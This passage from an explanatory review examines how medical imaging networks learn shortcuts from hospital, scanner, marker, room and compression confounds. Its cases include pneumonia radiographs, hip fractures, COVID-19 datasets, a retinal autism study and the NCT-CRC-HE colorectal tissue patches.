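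The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled patients. Within each hospital, it barely outperformed the network trained only on Mount Sinai's patients (0.805 against 0.802) and did no better than the one trained only on the NIH's (0.733 against 0.750). Its higher pooled score came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital. An AUC pooled across hospitals should therefore be read alongside the AUC within each one.

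The same network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below 0.931 but higher than either of the others. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the comparison is too imprecise to show whether pooling the hospitals helped or harmed performance.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied:

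| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the link between hospital and pneumonia grew stronger, the networks scored higher at the hospitals they were trained on and lower in Indiana. Only the network trained on the balanced set did about as well in Indiana as it did internally, and its internal score was the lowest of the five. The confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap, but the scores there fall steadily as the imbalance grows in either direction.

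Features that identified the hospital were spread across the whole radiograph. When 100 NIH images were each divided into a 7 by 7 grid, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that mark left and right were especially influential, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source because so many other regions also identified it.

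The problem also occurs when a model is developed and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable radiograph came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found the reason only when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images contained distinctive text and were stored in the hospital archive as negatives, with air in white.

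### Hip fractures within one hospital system

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 12 machines, all within Mount Sinai's hospital system. About 3% of the radiographs had a fracture. They also collected five patient variables (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 variables about how the hospital handled the examination, such as the scanner, department, technician and order priority.

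The model detected fractures from the image alone with an AUROC of 0.78. Similar models distinguished the two most common scanners with an AUROC of 1.00, the two most common manufacturers with 0.98, and priority orders from other orders with 0.79. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve this.

In the study by Badgeley and colleagues, the perfect score was for recognising the scanner. Their best prediction of hip fractures, from the image and all the other variables, had an AUROC of 0.91. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a framework for finding shortcuts, instead lists a scanner's identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy as a documented example.

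To find out whether the image model depended on the other variables, the team built small test sets. Each contained all 207 fracture images from the original test set and about as many images without a fracture. In successive sets, the patients without fractures resembled the patients with fractures in more and more respects:

| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
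| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than chance (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A study that adjusted only for age and sex would have found almost nothing wrong.

The scanner may not account for the whole loss. The last step matched many hospital variables at once, and the step before it, which added the patients' symptoms and body-mass index, had already evened out the odds of fracture between the two most used machines. The model was also poorly equipped to detect fractures. The team took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per image, and fitted a simple classifier to those numbers, rather than training a whole network on radiographs. The scanner model predicted eight of the ten numbers better than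 any other recorded variable did, so the classifier received plenty of information about the machine and perhaps very little about fine fracture lines.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed with images from an Australian emergency department. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and matched patients. The test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match on, but the result suggests that a fracture model does not have to depend on how the hospital handled the patient. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed a fracture. Their software first located the hip joint and cropped the image to it, which kept fine detail and removed the edges, where text and markers tend to be. Badgeley and colleagues think the cropping may have helped, though the two projects differed in too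 many ways to be sure.

### COVID-19 cases and controls from separate collections

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee imitated the datasets behind many early COVID-19 models by combining 408 positive radiographs from publications and websites with 112,120 negatives from the NIH. They also assembled a dataset that they expected to be less confounded, because all of it came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several.

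The networks' AUROC fell from 0.995 on held-out images from their training dataset to 0.70 on the other dataset. When the datasets were swapped, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76. These drops removed 60% and 47% of the networks' advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem, as the Valencia positives and negatives still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

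The drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because published radiographs may show more obvious disease than those of the Valencia patients, whose positive labels came from laboratory tests. The drop also remained when they used simpler networks.

To see what the networks were using, the team swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. On the negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost even. On the positive image, the odds fell, but the model still gave a probability of about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by more than 600, though the probability remained below 1%. These single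 examples show that a marker or a patient's position can influence the score, but they don't measure how often it determines the diagnosis. The networks could also pick up real signs of disease. A second kind of network, which the team trained to make negative radiographs look positive, made the lungs more opaque as well as changing the markers and borders.

Janizek uses the term "worst-case confounding" for data in which every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from another. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), he also warned that techniques for reducing weaker links fail when the link is perfect. They fail because neither collection contains both positive and negative images. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients. DeGrave thought clinical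 use was rare or non-existent, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Some published datasets differed in more than their scanners. Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel report in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks* that the most common combination of datasets in peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers paired sick adults with children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, who served as controls.

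Researchers tested how a correlation between age group and diagnosis affects neural networks, using ordinary pneumonia and images of children from Guangzhou and adults from the NIH. They started with equal numbers of children and adults with and without pneumonia, then varied how strongly age group and diagnosis were correlated in training. When one age group supplied all the pneumonia images and the other all the controls, the networks sorted patients by age group. On a balanced test set, the networks correctly classified every image whose combination of age group and diagnosis had appeared in training, but at most 4% of the other images.

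In a test of a weaker link between age and diagnosis, 85% of the training images for each diagnosis came from one age group and 15% from the other. The networks then detected only 4% of the adults with pneumonia, compared with 75% after balanced training. The AUROC among adults fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, because the networks still ranked sick adults above healthy ones almost as well as before but scored nearly every adult below the threshold. They did much better on children, perhaps because the children's images were more uniform. As Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, the two collections also differed in scanners, protocols and processing, so age may not have been the cue the networks used.

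Later work suggests that careful collection helps. Zhang and colleagues compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in several COVID-19 datasets. They found differences in both properties in COVIDx, an early public dataset made by computer scientists, but in neither property in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for this and adds that collecting more data does not necessarily help.

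### Printed labels, beans and beer

Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study of side markers and other labels in radiographs. Paul Yi and colleagues used 40,561 upper-limb radiographs from a Stanford collection. To separate normal from abnormal images, they trained one network on the original images, one on images with a black box over the label, and one on the labels alone.

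The network that received only the labels reached an AUROC of 0.638, so some labels appeared on abnormal images more often than others did. A radiologist then inspected heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influence a network's output, for 500 test images. The heatmaps highlighted the label in 89% of images for the network trained on the original images, and the bones and other anatomy in 91% for the network trained on images with the labels covered.

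The accuracy figures suggest a smaller problem than the heatmaps do. On test images from the same collection, a network trained without the labels did slightly better than the first network, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.844. It should have done worse if the first network's accuracy had depended mostly on the labels. The labels offered some information about the diagnosis, but a network could do without it. A heatmap that highlights a label is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy depends on that label.

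Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans, using knee radiographs from a large US osteoarthritis study. The task should have been impossible, but ZME Science gives the accuracy as 73% for beer and 63% for beans. Using the same collection of more than 25,000 radiographs, networks identified the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%.

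An accuracy of 73% would be unremarkable if 73% of the patients abstained from beer, because always predicting abstention would be just as accurate. ZME Science calls the results statistically significant but doesn't say how many patients abstained. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026), a commentary on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy as moderate. The study also can't establish that equipment explains the result, because drinking habits may vary with sex, age and place, and a knee radiograph contains information about the patient as well as the clinic.

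The team tried to remove confounds such as equipment and clinic markers, with only marginal success. According to Hill, when the researchers prevented a network from learning one of these cues, it learned another that it had not used before. The available cues included the year of the radiograph. Similarly, Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. A list of removed confounds is therefore poor evidence that none remain.

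### Acquisition settings, race and missed diagnoses

Acquisition confounds can also affect some groups of patients more than others. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could identify patients' race from chest radiographs, and that body build did not explain this ability. A model given only body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.55, while image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with a similar index. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) examined whether models underdiagnose patients in under-served groups, meaning that they wrongly label sick patients as healthy. Those patients may then go untreated.

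Lotter (2024) found that acquisition parameters (how staff take the radiograph) influence a network's recognition of race, and that mitigating these factors reduces the underdiagnosis bias. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites Lotter's paper.

For example, in a hospital where patients of one race more often have their radiographs taken on a portable machine, the machine's noise and contrast would be evidence of race, even if the patients' lungs looked the same. If a model also gave lower scores to images from that machine, a single threshold for everyone would miss more of the sick patients in that group. Correcting the scores for the acquisition would help without using race. But Lotter reported only a reduction in the bias, so acquisition may not be its only cause, and a network may recognise race in other ways too.

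### Naming the dataset

The hospitals in these early studies differed in obvious ways, such as inverted images and distinctive markers. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested whether networks could still recognise the source of an image after a reasonable effort to remove such differences. They took 100,000 frontal chest radiographs from each of four widely used public datasets: three American (NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) and one Spanish (PadChest).

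They saved all the images as JPEGs with the same compression setting, resized them to the same dimensions and normalised their brightness. They then cropped each image to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear, with black squares. No patient appeared in both the training and test images. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a dataset's images that the network identifies correctly with the share of its predictions for that dataset that are correct. Random guessing among the four datasets would score about 25%.

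| What the network received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Lung region with the corners covered | 99.3% |
| Lung and heart tissue only | 99.0% |
| Lung region cut into patches, patches shuffled | 97.8% |
| Lung region shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7% |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6% |
| Map of the areas the organs cover | 86.6% |
| Lung region with all its pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Random changes to brightness and texture during training, combined with image blending, lowered the first figure only to 96.0%. Saving every file with the same JPEG setting could not have erased all signs of earlier processing, as the double compression example showed, but a network that still succeeds at 32 by 32 pixels doesn't need fine compression traces.

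Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture drive the result and that organ shapes are largely irrelevant. The score with shuffled pixels supports the first claim, since shuffling destroys every shape and leaves little besides the distribution of brightness. The second claim is harder to accept, because outlines without texture were enough for a score of 88.6%. The lungs filled about 33% of the average PadChest image and 26% of the average CheXpert image, which could reflect different patients or different framing. The datasets may also contain different mixtures of disease, so the scores shouldn't count entirely as evidence of device fingerprints.

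The experiment tested whether networks could identify an image's source dataset, and none of them diagnosed disease. The result matters to people who pool public datasets to get more training images. If the rate of a disease differs between the datasets, as pneumonia did between Mount Sinai and the NIH, a network could use an image's source to predict the disease, even after standard cleaning.

The same concern applies to foundation models, which developers train once on a very large collection and then adapt to many tasks. The 2026 comparison described earlier found that these models' features can reveal the scanner's manufacturer and, less reliably, the institution. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in such features can spread to every task that developers build on them. Whether they spread depends partly on the new task's data. If positive and negative cases come equally from all the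 scanners, a model gains little by recognising the scanner.

A foundation model can also retain more of this kind of information than an ordinary network. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* describes a study by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which a chest X-ray foundation model encoded patients' protected characteristics more strongly than a network trained for the specific task. Its performance at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below that of the ordinary network across all groups. The study concerned race and sex, so it is only indirect evidence about scanners. *RoentMod* (2026) still lists differences between institutions, and between intensive care and outpatient clinics, among the well-established causes of shortcuts in chest radiographs.

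### When the machine reflects how ill the patient is

Some device differences carry real clinical information. Images from portable machines are more likely to show pneumonia because the patients are sicker, and a model that takes this into account will make better predictions. Radiologists also need to know how an image was taken. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), which tested networks on medical images with parts masked, a radiologist commented that the diagnosis in one chest radiograph depended heavily on the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from front to back with a portable machine and from back to front with a fixed one. The radiologist added that fluid around the lungs would be hard to rule out in the front-to-back view.

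The radiologist was using the view to interpret a shadow in the image, but a model that relies on a shortcut raises the score whether or not there is a shadow. The shortcut also can't distinguish between two patients on the same ward whose radiographs come from the same machine, which is where a doctor needs help.

Within Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department. The odds at Mount Sinai were about 43 times those at the NIH, partly because the two hospitals labelled their images differently. Pooling datasets can therefore make an image's source look far more informative than it would be within any one hospital.

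Zech and colleagues give a similar example in which the cue comes from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Its predictions would be right for many patients in the dataset, but in an emergency department it could miss patients with a collapsed lung who had not yet received a tube.

Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous system could benefit from information about the patient and the hospital, even if nobody knows it is using it. But a doctor who combines the model's score with what they already know may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of pneumonia start out even, being on the ward favours pneumonia by 2 to 1, and the shadows in the radiograph favour it by 3 to 1. The correct odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If the model has already inferred the ward from the image, its score is 6 to 1, and a doctor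 who then also allows for the ward arrives at 12 to 1, or 92%.

In the hip fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that received both together. The loss is small, but the AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it wouldn't reveal probabilities that are too high for all of them. They favour entering such information openly as separate inputs, so that a doctor can see how much of the prediction comes from the image.

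A test at another hospital may not expose a shortcut that comes from a common medical practice, such as taking portable machines to the sickest patients, because the other hospital does the same. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks could still recognise the beam direction and the patient's sex in images from new hospitals. The differences in patient positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both of its datasets. The COVID-19 networks lost about half their performance on outside data, and such cues could account for some of what remained. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee therefore attributed only a minority of the original performance to signs of COVID-19.

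## Documented cases in clinical photographs and microscope images

### Autism and photographs of the retina

Clinicians diagnose autism from a child's behaviour and development. *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reported that neural networks could recognise it without error from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The study included 958 children and teenagers. The networks' AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all 1.00.

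A link between autism and the retina is plausible. The retina and the brain are connected during embryonic development, and earlier studies had found a thinner layer of retinal nerve fibres in autistic people. A smaller study had already reported detecting autism from retinal photographs with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91. But a plausible link does not imply that a test could be perfect. For comparison, Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.94 for a widely used questionnaire about toddlers.

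The study ruled out some simple explanations. Half of the participants had an autism diagnosis and half were typically developing, and both groups had the same average age (7.8 years) and the same share of boys (82%). The researchers divided the data by participant, so photographs of a child's left and right eyes never ended up on opposite sides of the split. Age, sex and leakage therefore can't account for the result. The two groups' photographs, however, had different origins:

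| | Autistic participants | Typically developing participants |
|---|---|---|
| How they entered the study | Recruited by the psychiatry department | Selected from the eye department's existing photographs |
| Period | April to October 2022 | December 2007 to February 2023 |
| Room | A space set aside for autistic patients | A general eye examination room |
| Text panels in the picture | Not mentioned | On most photographs |

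The description of the rooms comes from the study, as quoted in a January 2024 critique on the website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism. The hospital had made the separate space for autistic children warm and welcoming, and caregivers stayed with them to keep them calm. As a result, the diagnosis determined where a child was photographed.

A retinal photograph shows only the inside of the eye, not the room, but a network could still detect a different camera, exposure setting or export program. Room lighting might also matter, because the pupil opens wider in the dark and a narrow pupil can leave parts of the picture dim. The main text of the study doesn't name a camera, although that is the first thing a reader would need to know.

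The text panels, which gave the patient's age, sex and examination date, are a stronger hint that the files had different histories. Kim and colleagues removed the panels by cropping 10% from the top and bottom of the images, then shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping does not remove the effects of any compression or resizing by the program that added the text.

The camera alone could produce an AUROC of 1.00 only if the two groups were photographed with almost entirely different cameras. Suppose one camera took all the photographs of autistic children and 5% of those of typically developing children. A model that recognised only this camera would tie on 5% of the pairs and rank the rest correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.975. The AUROC would reach 0.995, which rounds to 1.00, only if the camera took no more than 1% of the photographs of typically developing children. The hospital's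 records should show whether the overlap was that small.

### What the study's other results suggest

Kim and colleagues also tried to separate severe autism from milder autism. This comparison used only autistic children, all photographed in the dedicated space, so the difference between the two rooms could not help. The networks did far worse:

| Task | Photographs | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
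|---|---|---|
| Autistic or typically developing | 1,890 | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
| Severity scored by a trained examiner (ADOS-2) | 305 | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) |
| Severity from a questionnaire, usually completed by a caregiver (SRS-2) | 556 | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.50) |

One would expect this pattern if the networks had separated the groups by how the photographs were taken. It might also appear if the retina differed in autism but varied little with severity. Splitting a continuous scale in two is also harder than telling two distinct groups apart, and the severity networks had fewer photographs to learn from. Kim and colleagues suggest that the examiner's score worked better than the questionnaire because a trained professional assesses severity more accurately. That could explain the gap between the two scales, but it does not explain why the networks recognised autism perfectly.

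To see which parts of each photograph the networks needed, the researchers next made a heatmap for each one and blacked out the least important areas in steps of 5%. The AUROC for autism did not fall noticeably even with 95% of the image blacked out, which left about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. For severity on the examiner's scale, the networks needed 70% of the image to reach an AUROC of 0.70.

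The heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and Kim and colleagues conclude that this area is crucial for recognising autism. They argue that a thinner nerve fibre layer tends to go with a smaller disc. But noise, colour and compression affect the whole picture, so even a small patch could contain traces of the camera, just as small patches of Zech and colleagues' chest radiographs contained traces of the hospital. Differences in exposure or sharpening should also be easy to detect at the disc, because it is bright and has a distinct rim.

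Erasing the disc and keeping a patch of the same size elsewhere would be more informative. If the AUROC stayed at 1.00, the disc could not be essential. The patches would also need the same shape in every photograph. In the published test, the researchers derived the blacked-out area from the model's heatmap of each image, so its shape might itself have revealed the group.

Another test measured the networks' uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). It averaged 0.01 on the study's own test photographs and 0.8 on 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks recognise unfamiliar cases. But the public photographs differed in source as well as disease, so a network that relied on signs of the equipment used could also produce high uncertainty.

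The researchers had left out 38 photographs of healthy eyes from the same collection because their own data already included healthy participants. Those photographs would have been a useful test, because most of the people in them were presumably not autistic and a network that recognised autism should have classified most of them as typically developing. Wrong or uncertain classifications would have suggested that the network was relying on the source of the photographs, though an unfamiliar camera can also confuse a model that recognises real disease.

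Some of the study's checks could not distinguish between the explanations. The results stayed near 1.00 when the researchers changed the proportions of training and test data, and when they included only four-year-olds. A difference in equipment would have been present in all of those subsets.

### The dispute over the autism result

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single hospital may limit how well their findings generalise, but they also present it as an advantage because it controlled for variation in photography settings. That would be a good defence if both groups had been photographed in the same room, with the same camera, during the same period. Sharing a hospital is not enough, since at Mount Sinai a network could distinguish ward radiographs from emergency department radiographs without error.

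One argument in the critique on Thinking Person's Guide to Autism is that the network must have detected the difference between the rooms, which the author considers obvious from the perfect score. Using different rooms is a serious flaw in the design, but the score alone can't establish what the network detected. The network could have responded to the children's behaviour during the examination rather than to equipment. A child who finds it hard to keep still or look at a target may produce a blurred or off-centre photograph. That behaviour is related to autism but isn't a change in the retina.

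The other argument is that the network's predictions matched every label. Clinicians overlook some autistic people, so a network that really recognised autism should have found at least one undiagnosed child among the 479 controls. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it is weaker than it sounds because a test set with 15% of the participants contains only about 72 controls. Kim and colleagues cite a US estimate that 1 in 36 children is autistic. If clinicians missed a tenth of them, about 1 child in 360 would be autistic without a diagnosis, and a test set of 72 controls would include such a child only about one time in five.

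The evidence therefore fits an acquisition confound but does not prove one. No published correction, reanalysis or replication seems to settle the matter. For a convincing replication, researchers would need to photograph autistic and typically developing children in the same room, with the same camera and export settings, and in mixed order. Until someone does this, the AUROC of 1.00 shows that the networks could separate two sets of photographs, but it is not a reliable estimate of how well they recognise autism.

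Further work has nevertheless built on near-perfect results like these. Smithsonian magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD* describes a project by Edward Kang, who won second place in a 2026 US science competition. Kang thought it was fairly easy to tell autistic people from others because existing studies had "already achieved close to 100 percent accuracy", and he moved on to distinguishing between disorders. His tool averages the predictions of several networks to make them more reliable.

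Averaging networks cancels the errors they make independently, but not an error they share because they all learned from the same confounded photographs. Kim and colleagues also combined networks, using five, but a single network had already reached 1.00.

### Rulers, image borders and pictures from the web

Other confounds in clinical photographs are easier to see, such as the rulers dermatologists may place beside worrying lesions to record their size. According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Roberto Novoa of Stanford University noticed that an early network for recognising skin cancer had learned to associate rulers with cancer. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it can't show how much of the network's accuracy came from rulers. As with chest tubes in radiographs, a model that relies on rulers could miss a cancer that doctors hadn't considered worrying enough to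 measure.

The black border around a retinal photograph is less conspicuous because every photograph has one. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examined RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, by breaking its internal activity into separate features that each respond to a particular kind of pattern. For each of four conditions (glaucoma, cataract, short-sightedness and age-related macular degeneration), the study selected the four features that best separated images with the condition from those without it. It added three features related to being 60 or older, for a total of 19.

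An ophthalmologist then looked at the six images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant areas marked. She did not know why the study had selected the features or how its software had labelled them. She judged 13 features clinically meaningful and located them in places such as the optic disc, the blood vessels and areas of atrophied tissue. She rejected the other six, four of which the software had independently flagged as responding to the image's border or quality.

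These four features had been among the best in the dataset at predicting a condition or the patient's age, so they are possible shortcuts. They aren't proven ones, because a classifier built on RETFound might ignore them and because disease sometimes causes poor image quality. A cataract, for example, clouds the lens and can blur a photograph of the retina behind it. A border feature would be harder to explain this way, unless the disease changes how the patient sits at the camera or how wide the pupil opens. The opinion also comes from only one ophthalmologist.

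Pictures collected from the web raise a more basic problem, because it may be unknown who took them, with what equipment, or how the subject was diagnosed. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports on research that used one such dataset to train networks to detect autism from pictures of children. The person who compiled the dataset took the pictures from various websites and shared them on Kaggle, a platform for datasets and machine-learning competitions. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia doubted that the children or their families had agreed to this use.

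Another objection in the article is that the pictures vary so much for reasons unrelated to autism that any facial differences would be much harder to detect. This is true if lighting, pose and image quality vary in the same way in both groups. If the autistic children's pictures came from different kinds of websites, the same variation could make the groups easier to separate. High accuracy on such a dataset would then not show that the pictures contain signs of autism. The Transmitter's report documents the wide use of an unsuitable dataset, but it does not measure how much any network relied on the source of the pictures.

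### Colour in colorectal tissue images

Microscope images provide the clearest documented case in which JPEG compression differs between the classes a network has to learn. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns much of the rest pink. A scanner photographs the whole slide, and developers cut the image into small patches. Laboratories use different stains, scanners and software, so their images can look different even when the tissue is similar.

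NCT-CRC-HE is a widely used collection of such patches from people with colorectal cancer. Its training set has 100,000 patches from 86 slides, and its test set has 7,180 patches from 50 other patients. The task is to assign each patch to one of nine tissue classes, such as fat, muscle, normal bowel lining or cancer. A model can learn shortcuts for these labels just as it can for a patient's diagnosis. The two sets share no patients, but the same processing faults may affect the same classes in both.

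Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, tested how far a program could get with colour alone. They reduced each patch to three numbers, its average red, green and blue, and trained a simple classifier on them. Another classifier used a colour histogram, which counts how often each colour intensity occurs but ignores where it occurs. They compared both with EfficientNet-B0, a small neural network that saw the whole patch. The table gives the percentage of test patches that each method classified correctly:

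| Tissue | Three colour averages | Colour histogram | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Fat | 75.2 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| Debris | 68.7 | 57.5 | 98.2 |
| Cancer cells | 48.6 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| Mucus | 44.1 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Smooth muscle | 33.8 | 55.2 | 99.2 |
| Lymphocytes | 33.6 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Normal bowel lining | 30.5 | 60.5 | 97.6 |
| Tissue around the cancer | 20.7 | 46.1 | 80.8 |
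| All patches | 53.8 | 82.2 | 97.7 |

Three numbers were enough to classify 53.8% of the patches correctly, compared with about 11% for random guessing. This is partly because the background class is easy. The unweighted average of the nine class accuracies is 50.5%, or 44.4% without background.

Colour can be a legitimate cue here, because stains are meant to make tissues look different. Lymphocytes are immune cells with large, dark nuclei, so a patch full of them should be more purple than a patch of fat, which is mostly empty space. A pathologist would use that difference too. The accuracies of 53.8% and 82.2% therefore reflect both real differences between tissues and differences in staining, scanning and processing, and they don't show on their own how much each contributes.

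The dataset's makers used the Macenko method to match each image's stain colours to a reference. Ignatov and Malivenko found that almost half of the debris patches in the test set had an excessive blue tint and an artificial texture. They suspect that the adjustment pushed blue values above 255, the highest value the files can store, and that the software reduced them to 255. Neighbouring pixels with values of 260 and 300, for example, would both become 255, and the texture between them would disappear. Most of the background patches were too damaged to have any biological meaning, yet even the simplest classifier recognised almost all of them.

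Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, looked for the origin of the blue tint in a sample of 13,500 training patches. They divided each patch's average blue by the sum of its average red and green, and counted patches with a ratio of 0.8 or more as strongly blue. In the published dataset, 2.30% of the debris patches were strongly blue, compared with 0.28% of all patches. They chose the threshold from the upper end of the debris distribution, so the 2.30% is not an independent estimate of how many patches have the fault. Even so, the percentages imply that nearly all the strongly blue patches were debris.

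When the team reapplied the Macenko method to the unadjusted originals, no debris patch passed the threshold. The problem therefore seems to come from how the dataset's makers set up the method, perhaps from their choice of reference image, rather than from the method itself.

Rodrigues and colleagues also measured how much colour information remained after different adjustments. They gave a simple classifier 40 statistics about each patch's colours and brightness, with no information about shapes or positions. Separately, they trained EfficientNet-B0 on the patches themselves:

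| Version of the patches | Accuracy from colour statistics | Accuracy of the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| StainNet adjustment | 80.9% | 90.5% |
| Macenko adjustment | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Reinhard adjustment | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Black and white | 60.4% | 89.5% |

None of the colour adjustments removed much of the information. Even in black and white, the classifier used the statistics to identify the tissue in 60.4% of patches. It must have relied on brightness, because it had no access to structure. The background and fat classes remained distinct under every method. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute part of this to real biological differences that no adjustment should remove.

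The neural network's accuracy hardly changed, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. So colour was enough to classify most patches, but the network also worked without it, just as Yi's networks worked without the printed labels on arm radiographs.

That result can't rule out other shortcuts, because a network without colour can still use compression patterns as well as tissue structure. The team also split the data into training and test sets by individual patch and did not analyse it by patient. Patches from one slide could therefore appear in both sets, which may have inflated all the accuracies in the table.

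### JPEG damage in the same images

The dataset's files are in TIFF format, which can store an image without loss, but Ignatov and Malivenko found the block patterns of earlier JPEG compression in them. Someone had apparently saved the patches as JPEGs, probably after the colour adjustment, and then converted them to TIFF. The conversion made the dataset about ten times larger without restoring any lost detail. A developer who checked only the file format would have missed the JPEG compression.

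Compression strength varied by tissue type. Many fat and background patches had severe block patterns, which Ignatov and Malivenko attribute to a JPEG quality setting between 30 and 60. They put the setting above 70 for debris and normal bowel lining. They estimated these values from the appearance of the patches, since the files no longer contain the original settings. Compression also varied within almost every class, which suggests that the dataset's makers used more than one processing pipeline. Because the classes overlap, compression is less reliable for identifying tissue than it would be if each class had a single setting.

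A network can detect block patterns with only a few simple filters, so Ignatov and Malivenko warn that compression could become one of its main cues. Their small network reached 97.7% accuracy and outperformed every earlier model they listed, including large models designed for tissue images. The best of those had reached 97.0%. In their view, a model doesn't need advanced knowledge of tissue to do well on this test.

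This is a strong reason not to use the dataset to rank such models, but weaker evidence that the small network relied on compression. During training, Ignatov and Malivenko randomly changed the patches' colours and contrast and added noise and blur, which should have made exact colours and fine block patterns less reliable cues.

Rodrigues and colleagues measured the damage with BRISQUE, a score that estimates how distorted an image is without comparing it to an undamaged original. Background patches had the worst scores, and almost all pairs of classes differed significantly. Fat did not differ significantly from the tissue around the cancer, although Ignatov and Malivenko had singled out fat as severely compressed.

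BRISQUE also responds to blur, noise and changes in contrast, so a poor score is not a measurement of JPEG damage. Smooth images tended to get worse scores (the correlation between the amount of texture and the distortion score was −0.50). Background is naturally smooth, which makes block patterns easier to see, so part of a background patch's poor score could reflect what the patch shows rather than how it was saved.

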